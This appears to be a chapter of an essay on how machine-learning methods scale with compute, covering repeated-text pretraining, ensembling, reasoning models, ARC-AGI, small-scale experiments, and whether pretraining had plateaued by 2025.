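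Wang and colleagues describe other recent attempts to get better results from larger networks. In 2024, two teams used residual connections to train wider networks and improved their results, but gained little from extra depth. Jesse Farebrother and colleagues changed the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. Their network predicted future reward by choosing among ranges of values instead of giving a single number, which let them train deeper networks. Wang and colleagues' sorting task is also a choice among options, and they suggest that this may be part of why both methods scale.

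### Using compute when the text runs out

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that the text on the web grows by about 3 percent a year, while the compute used to pretrain language models grows fourfold. A developer with spare compute can train on the same text several times, and each full pass is called an epoch. According to earlier work summarised in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), training on the same text for up to four epochs is nearly as good as training on fresh text, but after that the gains from more compute quickly shrink.

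Kim and colleagues tested how far that limit depends on the method. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute, and measured the pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. With standard settings, too many epochs made the loss rise, because the model was memorising its training text. Larger models didn't help much either, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

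They then tuned the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the model's parameters slightly at every step and so makes memorising harder. Developers usually set it to 0.1, a value from the paper that introduced GPT-3 in 2020. For the largest models here, the best value was about 30 times higher. With weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs all tuned for each size, the loss fell steadily as the models grew:

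loss = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

N is the number of parameters in billions. At 1.4 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss only about 0.04 above its floor of 3.43, so making a single model larger could reduce the loss only slightly.

To get below that floor, the team trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Each model starts from different random parameters, so the models learn somewhat different patterns and make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the projected limit for a single model of any size. Ensembles improved further when their members trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than was best for a model used alone.

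| Recipe, all with 200 million tokens | Loss | How obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, best size | 3.75 | measured |
| Tuned, one unlimited model | 3.43 | extrapolated |
| Tuned, unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 | extrapolated |
| Tuned, unlimited number of unlimited models | 3.17 | extrapolated |

Lowering the loss from 3.75 to 3.17 means that the model gives the correct next token about 1.8 times as much probability on average. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the last row. That estimate assumes an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, which nobody can train, so the 3.75-fold saving in text that they measured with five models of 1.4 billion parameters is more useful.

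Saving text this way takes a lot of compute. If each of those five models trained for 16 epochs, as the team's rule of thumb suggests, the ensemble took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is roughly 10,000 times the compute developers would normally use on 200 million tokens if compute were their main constraint. Running the result need not take as much compute, however. The team had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on that text and the original text, and the single model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage.

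Another of the team's experiments shows how much of this comes from tuning and how much from a new method. The team gave an existing model extra training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text and tested it on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Change, added to those above | Average score |
|---|---|
| Default settings | 30.6% |
| Smaller batches | 34.5% |
| Repeated text | 35.8% |
| Ensemble of eight models | 40.6% |

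Smaller batches alone account for almost four of the ten points gained. The ensemble also beat the 39.2 percent scored by a model trained with default settings on all 73 billion tokens of the collection. Kim and colleagues describe this as a 17.5-fold reduction in data. That figure is probably too high, because better settings might also have helped the model trained on all the text.

*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) later pushed repetition further, training models of 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. It raised and lowered the learning rate in cycles and saved a copy of the model at the end of each cycle, which produced many different models without starting each one from scratch. Most copies also learned from the predictions of the copy before. Using about 56 epochs in total, the combined copies matched eight separately trained models that had used 256. The loss kept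 falling up to 960 epochs, but only from 3.003 at 256 epochs to 2.987 at 960, so this method too may be close to saturation.

Bad tuning can also distort a scaling law. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) found that under a recent recipe for repeated text, spending more than about 10¹⁹ FLOP on 100 million tokens would make the model worse. The recipe used the same settings at every scale. Baron and colleagues searched for the best settings at 110 combinations of data, model size and epochs, and found that the best weight decay rises about 2.5-fold when the model is ten times larger and about 4.6-fold when there are ten times as many epochs. After they corrected the settings and added ensembling, the loss kept falling, from 3.27 at 10¹⁹ FLOP to under 3.20 at 10²⁰, while the old recipe never got below 3.35.

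All these experiments used very little text. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that the savings stayed about the same, but the largest language models train on thousands of times more.

### Diffusion models and an untuned rival

An ordinary language model predicts each token from the ones before it, while a masked diffusion model learns by filling in tokens hidden at random. Earlier studies had found that diffusion models needed up to 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss, but the models in those studies saw each token only once. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained 100 models of each kind on small amounts of repeated text. With 100 million tokens, the ordinary models improved for 50 epochs and then got worse, while the diffusion models were still improving at 500 and ended with a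 lower loss. Different tokens are hidden in each epoch, so a diffusion model gets new prediction tasks from the same text.

The new method's apparent returns to compute may depend on the weight decay used. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained both kinds of model with a weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues found far too low for repeated text. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested whether that mattered in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* They trained models of about 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens and averaged their scores on six tests of language and common sense.

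| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, default settings | 46.8% |
| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Ordinary, weight decay raised to 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Ordinary, with dropout | 51.3% |

Dropout, a technique more than a decade old, switches off a random share of the network's internal values at each training step, in this case a tenth. With dropout, the ordinary model gained more than the diffusion model had. Gao and colleagues also hid random tokens from an ordinary model, which raised its score to 48.0 percent, almost exactly the diffusion model's result. This suggests that the diffusion model's advantage came from the noise and not from the rest of the diffusion method.

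*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu et al., 2025) reports that adding noise helps ordinary models but does not close the gap with diffusion models. The table above, however, compares tuned ordinary models with a diffusion model that might also have improved with tuning. It is therefore still unclear which kind of model does better with repeated text. Either way, testing an ordinary model with default settings is a poor way to judge how much compute can help when text is scarce.

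### Teaching models to use longer answers

Language models can also use more compute when they answer, as the poker programs did during play. Until 2024, this brought limited gains. Reasoning step by step helped large models, but they often failed to detect their own mistakes. If each step is right 95 percent of the time and the model never corrects a mistake, it gets a 20-step answer right 36 percent of the time and a 50-step answer right only 8 percent of the time. Correcting four out of five mistakes would raise the 50-step figure to 61 percent.

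Another approach was to generate many answers and take the most common one. *Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown and colleagues, 2024) found that the chance of getting at least one correct answer kept rising over thousands of attempts, but voting stopped helping after a few hundred. If a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, more votes only make the wrong answer more likely to win. The extra attempts are much more useful when a computer can check the answers, as it can with many programming tasks.

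Reinforcement learning changed this. OpenAI used it to train o1, released in September 2024, to reason at length before answering, and reported that accuracy rose both with more of this training and with more computation spent on each answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published details of a similar method. DeepSeek gave a base model mathematics and programming problems and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers. The model's accuracy on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. Its answers became much longer during training, and it began to recheck its work without being shown how.

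This training can only reinforce what the model sometimes does already. Suppose the model attempts each problem 16 times. If it succeeds on 5 percent of attempts, it will solve the problem at least once 56 percent of the time, and the training will have a success to reward. If it succeeds once in 2,000 attempts, the 16 attempts will include a success less than 1 percent of the time. DeepSeek's results fit this account. It trained a smaller base model, with 32 billion parameters, in much the same way, and that model reached only 47 percent on the competition. The same model reached 73 percent after learning from worked answers by DeepSeek's larger one, so it was capable of the skill but had not found it by trial and error. A laboratory that had tried the method only on weak base models could reasonably have given up on it.

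*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an idea of how much the change mattered. Three of its four measures cover general ability, mathematics and the length of software tasks that models can complete. On these, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, which tests unusual machine-learning problems and allows only five attempts with no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

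This is a record of released models, not a controlled experiment. Longer answers, more inference compute and heavier reinforcement learning all arrived within a few months, and Epoch AI cannot separate their effects. The gains are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers to provide the reward. In fields without such a check, the return to this kind of compute may be much lower.

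### ARC-AGI

François Chollet published the ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019 to test whether a program can work out a rule it has not met before. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles fairly easy. Chollet argued that larger language models were mainly memorising more patterns and would not learn to work out new rules just by getting bigger. For years the scores supported him. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, scored only 5 percent in 2024.

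In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each puzzle in a public set of grid puzzles. He kept the programs that reproduced the example grids, revised the promising ones, and solved about 50 percent of the puzzles without retraining the model. The extra compute helped because he could check each program against the examples.

That December, a version of OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1, scored 75.7 percent on the benchmark, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much compute per puzzle. OpenAI had included many of the public practice puzzles in its training data, so the scores did not purely measure how well the model handled unfamiliar rules. But practice puzzles had been public since 2019, and they had not been enough for earlier language models to score this high.

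As far as anyone can tell, a sceptic who said in early 2024 that pretraining larger models would not solve ARC-AGI was right. GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025 without reasoning training, scored only about 10 percent. But anyone who concluded from the early 2024 scores that compute would not help was proved wrong within a year. Chollet avoided this mistake because he had recommended searching for a solution to each puzzle, which uses compute when answering.

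In March 2025 Chollet and his colleagues released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, on which o3 scored about 3 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54 percent that December, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 85 percent in February 2026.

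## Whether small experiments show which methods will scale

Large training runs are expensive, so developers of language models try out new ideas on small models and scale up the ones that do best. This works if a method that is better for small models is also better for large ones. If a method helps only at large scale, developers will reject it after a small test, and a laboratory that can afford only small runs will never learn that it works.

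Gundlach and colleagues write the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C). If the old method uses compute C, the new one reaches the same performance with C / f(C). If f(C) is 2 at every scale, a small experiment measures it as well as a large one. If it is 1.1 in the small experiment and 50 at the scale of the final model, even an accurate experiment can lead the laboratory to drop the better method.

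### Looking for a 22,000-fold gain

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used results from more than 200 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, improvements in methods between 2014 and 2023 would equal a 22,000-fold increase in compute, a figure they called a naive extrapolation. Even a 10,000-fold gain doesn't appear directly in their data, and they warned that recent innovations might have little or no benefit at small scale.

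Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the gain to individual components. They took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The largest effect, 1.87-fold, came from changing where the network normalises its internal signals. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, gave 1.67-fold, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44-fold. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, gives 21.7. But the complete modern model was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, because the improvements partly overlap. Published estimates for changes the team did not test, such as better data, bring the total to about 76, which is still nearly 300 times smaller than the gain they were trying to explain.

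The team then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and fitted these curves:

- Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
- LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Setting the two losses equal makes f(C) proportional to C^0.28, so each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. This is why the measured advantage rose from 7.9 to 29 as the target became harder. If the curves are extended to lower compute, they cross near 10¹³ FLOP, and the LSTM would be the better choice below that point. However, the fits use only runs above 10¹⁶ FLOP. A Transformer without four of the later refinements had almost the same exponent as the modern one (0.089 against 0.093), so those refinements seem to help about equally at every scale.

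Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget that the team assigns to 2023, the gains over the LSTM multiply to about 3,360.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 |
| Better division of compute between model size and data | 3.7 |
| Other changes | 2.6 |

The first two changes depend on scale, and together they account for 88 percent of the total gain, measured logarithmically. The remaining gap between 3,360 and 22,000 could come from data selection, many small, unmeasured innovations, or errors in either estimate.

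A gain that grows with compute also makes it hard to say how fast methods are improving. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who keeps training the same kind of Transformer with more compute each year. The developer's efficiency advantage grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow when measured against a plain Transformer.

The extrapolation is very long. The models had 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the largest training run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by a rough count, so the 2023 figure is about 65,000 times larger. Even with the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent changes the total gain from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. Ho and colleagues' data also gave a much smaller advantage for the Transformer, 7.2-fold, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 46. The two scale-dependent changes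 remained the largest part of the total in all of Gundlach and colleagues' variations, so the claim that scale matters is better supported than any of the multipliers.

### A bottleneck misjudged from small models

The second scale-dependent change corrected a mistake about what was limiting language models. Training compute, C, is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so with fixed compute, a larger model must be trained on less text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues concluded in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the best N grows as C^0.73 and the best D as C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model more than five times larger but use less than twice as much text. On this account, model size was the main constraint, and developers were unlikely to run short of text.

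Developers built accordingly, as figures collected by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, show.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

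Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and found that model size and data should grow equally fast, each roughly with the square root of compute. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher and two other larger models on a wide range of tasks. The field had been training its models on far too little text, even though more was available.

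*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) traced much of the error to choices that distort small models more than large ones. Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding table out of their parameter counts because this gave cleaner curves, but that table holds most of a small model's parameters. Their method counts a model with 5.2 million parameters as having 0.33 million, and one with 902 million as having 826 million. This makes the larger model appear about 2,500 times the size of the smaller one, when it is actually 174 times the size. The best model size therefore seemed to rise much faster with compute than it really did.

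Their warm-up was the other main problem. Training usually starts with a low learning rate that rises over the first steps. Kaplan and colleagues used 3,000 such steps for nearly every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens, which is as many as a model with 80 million parameters should see in total at Chinchilla's ratio. With a small budget, a larger model was still warming up when its compute ran out, so smaller models trained for longer looked best. This problem disappeared at larger budgets, which again made the best model size seem to rise too fast with compute. Before an adjustment for batch size, Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for model size was 0.88. The 2024 paper reproduced that figure, then lowered it to 0.70 by counting the compute of the network's last layer and to 0.60 by also correcting the warm-up. Tuning the optimiser separately for each model size removed most of the remaining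 difference from Chinchilla's exponent.

Testing the two rules against each other on small models would not have revealed the mistake. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for how much compute Kaplan's rule wastes if Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted loss is correct. It gives these values:

| Training compute | Compute used by Kaplan's rule, relative to the best division |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.0 |
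| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.8 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 7.3 |

The last row probably exaggerates what developers lost, because they didn't follow the rule exactly. For Gopher's compute budget, the rule recommends about 800 billion parameters, which is far more than Gopher had. Ho and colleagues calculated that the correction reduced the compute needed for the largest models of the time by a factor of two to four.

### Gains from data and gains from models

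*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) seems to conflict with Gundlach and colleagues' emphasis on architecture. Patel and Han took public recipes for building and training models, and public collections of text, from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of old and new recipes with old and new text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Losses aren't comparable between models trained on different text, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the improvement in data had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and the improvement in recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much.

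Kaplan's mistake also does no harm at that scale, so a correction that gives a large developer a several-fold gain could have added almost nothing to the measured gain from models. The comparison also leaves out the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, which came before 2019. Patel and Han suggest another reason why the scale hides gains from models. Much research on models has gone into keeping training stable and affordable as networks and computing clusters grow, which doesn't help a small run that would not have broken down anyway.

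They also expect the gains from data to shrink in larger models. A small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully filtered text, but a large one can also learn from mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so developers would have to repeat it many times. The shortage would be severe because, by Patel and Han's account, developers train leading models on up to 100 times as much text as Chinchilla's rule recommends. That rule minimises only training compute, and a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

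If Patel and Han are right about both effects, their experiment overstates the gains from better data and understates the gains from better models, though it is hard to say by how much. Gundlach and colleagues found that refinements to the Transformer helped about equally at every scale they tested, but all their models were very small. They also cite a 2024 study by Jeffrey Li and colleagues, which used 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP and reported a tenfold gain from one new data set. Large gains from data may well persist, then, beyond the range Patel and Han tested.

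*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) accepts that past methods favoured large scale but questions whether future ones will. Perhaps researchers developed such methods because compute was growing. A laboratory that expects far more compute next year has little reason to look for the best use of a tiny run, and a laboratory without much compute can't test a method that needs a lot. Economists call this directed technical change. If compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to methods that get more out of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do.

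Recent work on training with repeated text gives this some support, since that work responds to a growing shortage of text. But compute grew throughout the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied, so their record can't show what researchers would have found without that growth. If the reply is right, the small gains measured at small scale partly reflect what researchers were looking for. That would matter for estimates of how fast automated AI research could advance on a fixed amount of compute.

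### Tuning, and the limits of extrapolation

In a 2025 survey, Margaret Li and colleagues concluded that scaling laws based on models with 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, blame poor tuning for this unreliability. They trained language models of 4 to 34 million parameters with many random choices of settings such as the learning rate, kept the best result at each size, and fitted a scaling law to predict the performance of models of up to 268 million parameters.

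| Combinations of settings tried at each size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No scaling law visible |
| 16 | Too noisy to fit reliably |
| 64 | Visible, but predicts poorly |
| 256 | Predicts accurately |

Small models are much harder to tune than large ones. Among models with 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the random combinations of settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A good method that is hard to tune can therefore lose a small-scale comparison that looks fair. Gundlach and colleagues tuned lightly by this standard. They tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes and kept most other settings fixed, which leaves doubt about how well LSTMs can scale. They mention a similar case, in which researchers long believed that SGD, a simple optimiser, was inherently worse for Transformers than the more elaborate Adam, until later work nearly closed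 the gap with better settings.

Long extrapolations can be unreliable even with good tuning. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same scaling law to separate samples of 128 runs at each size, the curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales. Each fit includes an estimate of the floor that the loss approaches, and the losses of small models are too far above that floor to give a precise estimate. At very large scales, the floor makes up most of the predicted loss, so a comparison of two methods there depends mostly on two poor estimates.

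Lourie and colleagues then tested whether a Transformer works better when it normalises its internal signals before each block of the network (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm), a question that researchers had needed nearly three years to settle. The original Transformer used post-norm, while later versions use pre-norm. The advantage of pre-norm is clearest in deep models, which take a lot of compute to test. The team trained both kinds at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, with 128 to 512 combinations of settings at each size. The whole experiment used about as much compute as a handful of runs with a billion parameters.

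Pre-norm was easier to tune and did better over the range the team tested. Beyond that range, post-norm appeared to overtake eventually if the team assumed each method had its own floor, but pre-norm stayed ahead if they assumed a shared one. They chose pre-norm, mainly because of the results near the tested range and the difficulty of tuning post-norm. The choice agrees with current practice, but the team knew the accepted answer before they started, so this isn't a blind test of their method.

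### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Pretraining loss usually falls smoothly as compute grows, but scores on particular tasks may not improve as smoothly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called such abilities emergent. A field that tracked only these scores would see no benefit from more compute until shortly before the jump.

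Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps were artefacts of how researchers scored the answers. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, build on their argument. Suppose an answer is T tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If L is the loss per token above its floor, and mistakes are independent, the chance of a correct answer is

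accuracy = e^(−L × T).

With Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, it takes about 90 times as much compute to halve L. For an answer of 30 tokens, starting from an invented loss of 0.20, this gives:

| Relative compute | L | Each token right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 82% | 0.2% |
| 90 | 0.10 | 90% | 5% |
| 8,100 | 0.05 | 95% | 22% |
| 729,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 47% |

A model in the first row would probably score zero on a test with 100 questions, even though its loss was falling at the same steady rate as it did later. A score that gives credit for each token would show the progress.

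Accuracy can also be misleading near the top of its range. A rise from 99 to 99.5 percent halves the number of errors, even though it looks like saturation. Fogelson and colleagues point out that if errors keep halving with each 90-fold increase in compute, the "number of nines" in a model's reliability grows steadily while its accuracy barely moves. Whether this counts as saturation depends on the use, because someone who needs thousands of correct steps in a row will notice the improvement, while someone who checks every answer may not.

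Scoring does not explain all the jumps. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that, even with smoother scores, models stayed near chance on some tasks until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Lourie and colleagues found that as few as 39 percent of tasks scaled reliably. On some tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones, and a public contest that began in 2022 collected 11 of these. When Wei and colleagues tested models trained with up to five times as much compute as those in the contest, performance started to rise again on six of the 11 tasks and kept getting worse on four.

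A team choosing only between two architectures can often compare pretraining loss instead of task scores. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding by Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same pretraining loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size or architecture. This does not hold when the data changes, so small experiments are less useful for choosing data.

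### How often small tests choose wrongly

In *DataDecide* (2025), Ian Magnusson and colleagues measured how often small experiments lead to the wrong choice of training data. They trained models on 25 collections of text, at sizes up to a billion parameters. In about 80 percent of pairs, the collection that did better at 150 million parameters also did better at a billion. They also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several small sizes, and none predicted better for the same compute. When the prediction is wrong, a team that follows it adopts the collection that is worse at scale and drops the better one. Many of the errors were probably between collections that differed little, but the experiments stopped at a billion parameters, far short of the largest models.

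A setting that works better in a small experiment can work worse in a larger one. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), language models with 35 million parameters did better when trained on a set of Wikipedia text for 36 passes than for 24. With 80 million parameters, 24 passes were clearly better, so the small test overstated how much repetition would help the larger models.

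*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes mistakes in the other direction. An AI agent designing image classifiers found that mixup, which trains a network on blends of two pictures, hurt a network with 5.8 million parameters, but it later helped one with 22 million. The agent had carried its earlier settings over to the larger network and rechecked them only when a person prompted it. (The task had also changed, from 10 kinds of object to 100, so size may not be the reason.)

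The risk also varies with the type of model. *Predictable Scaling* (2026) tested small stand-ins for four recommendation models and found that designs whose features interact in complicated ways were harder to predict. For one of them, DCN-v2, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was only about 0.5, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Nobody has a fair count, across the field, of how often small experiments favor methods that fail at scale and how often they reject methods that would have worked. Researchers see the first error when a large run fails, but they usually miss the second because they drop methods that do badly in small tests and never try them at scale. Laboratories' own records will therefore undercount missed gains. Popular histories of AI probably have the opposite bias, since people remember the neglected idea that later succeeded and forget the many that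 would have failed at any scale.

A team can reduce both errors by measuring the gain at two or more sizes and checking whether it rises or falls. Suppose one new method's compute-equivalent gain rises from 0.8 in the smallest test to 0.9 with ten times the compute, while another's falls from 1.5 to 1.2. Most teams would keep the second method and drop the first. If both gains keep changing by the same factor, another tenfold increase in compute brings the first to 1.01 and the second to 0.96.

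## Whether pretraining had reached its limit in 2024 and 2025

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict a huge collection of text. From GPT-3 onwards, developers had improved their models largely by using more compute for this stage. By late 2024, several well-placed people thought that this had stopped working. Outsiders couldn't check, because developers rarely publish results from their largest runs. OpenAI and Anthropic released some of theirs in November and December 2026.

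### The case for a limit

The best-known claim that pretraining had reached its limit came from Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company earlier that year. In November 2024 he told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Leaks to the press described the same trend at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*. CFG, a think tank, wrote it in reply to sceptics who had concluded that deep learning was hitting a wall.

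Sutskever went further in December, in a talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said, as quoted in Reuters' *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (2024). He argued that compute would keep growing but that "we have but one internet", and that the field had "hit peak data" (CEOInterviews, *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*). He compared text to fossil fuel. But he also believed that existing data could take AI further, according to a news report reposted by Low (2024). A year later, he divided the field's history into an age of research, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research to follow (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025).

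Sutskever had said that text was running out and that recent gains had been disappointing. Both could be true even if a larger run, or a better method on the same text, would still bring large gains. The claim that pretraining was over is much stronger, because it means no attainable method would have gained much from more compute.

The shortage of text was real, but when it would arrive depended on the methods developers used. In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026. Two years later, they estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. The estimate changed partly because researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could replace more polished sources, and that training on the same text several times still helped.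 The experiments on scarce text showed that better settings and ensembles can get still more out of the same text.

### How people received GPT-4.5

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had tried it early, indicated that it had taken roughly ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. He posted both models' answers to five questions and asked people online which they preferred. Most voters chose GPT-4's answer on four of the five. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of scaling, called GPT-4.5 a "nothing burger".

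OpenAI's own figures at the release were more favourable, at least next to GPT-4o, its standard model at the time.

| Model | Graduate-level science questions | School mathematics competition | Price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.6% | 9.3% | $2.50 |
| GPT-4.5 | 71.4% | 36.7% | $75 |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | 79.7% | 87.3% | $1.10 |

GPT-4.5 was much better than GPT-4o, but o3-mini, a small model trained to reason at length, beat it on both tests at a small fraction of the price per token. The difference in total cost was smaller, because reasoning models produce many more tokens per answer. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025.

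A customer choosing between these models had good reason to take o3-mini, and a company deciding where to spend its next billion dollars had good reason to favour reasoning over more pretraining. Pretraining was therefore a poor investment in 2025, but that doesn't show it had no returns left. To judge that, one would want to check whether the larger run had made the model better at predicting text.

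### OpenAI's record

OpenAI published that measurement 21 months later, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave the log-perplexity of the company's base models, which are its models as they are after pretraining. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to adopt the measure as a shared basis for safety standards, and accepted that publishing it would help competitors see where OpenAI stood.

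Log-perplexity is the same quantity as pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. Then do the same for every token in the test text and average the results:

log-perplexity = −(1/T) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T]

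Here T is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their contributions are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the average is 1.03. The least likely token accounts for about three-quarters of the total.

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, analysed the figures two days later. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of code from OpenAI's codebase, which the company had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain plotted log-perplexity against release date and fitted two straight lines. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

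A fall of 0.022 means the model gives the correct token about 2 percent more probability on average, and a fall of 0.156 means about 17 percent more. If the later rate held until November, log-perplexity fell by about 0.12 in nine months, compared with 0.07 over more than three years before that. METR estimates that the later rate was four to ten times the earlier one, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

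GPT-4.5, which critics took as evidence that pretraining had reached a limit, had about the same log-perplexity as GPT-5.5, which came out in 2026. It was therefore about a year ahead of OpenAI's other base models on the quantity that pretraining is meant to improve. Its larger training run had lowered its loss, though at a price few customers would pay. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2, by contrast, had nearly the same log-perplexity as GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier. Someone inside OpenAI who watched only its main products could easily have believed in a plateau.

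### Why a steady trend would have slowed down

Under a standard scaling law, each further multiplication of compute by the same factor lowers the loss by less, which is the opposite of the pattern in OpenAI's record. In Hoffmann and colleagues' law, halving the loss's excess above its floor takes 90 times as much compute, so if compute grows fourfold a year, the excess shrinks by about 19 percent a year. Starting from a hypothetical excess of 0.30, the loss would fall by 0.058 in the first year, then by 0.047, 0.038 and 0.030.

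The same arithmetic can test the idea that OpenAI's models were close to the floor in 2025. If fourfold growth in compute could lower the loss by only 0.022 a year, the loss would have been only about 0.1 above its floor, and the drop of 0.12 since February 2026 would have taken it below that floor. So either OpenAI's released models had not been getting the benefit of growing compute, or a change in method or data moved the curve. The test is rough because the exponent comes from other models and other text, but it is evidence against the view that nothing was left to gain.

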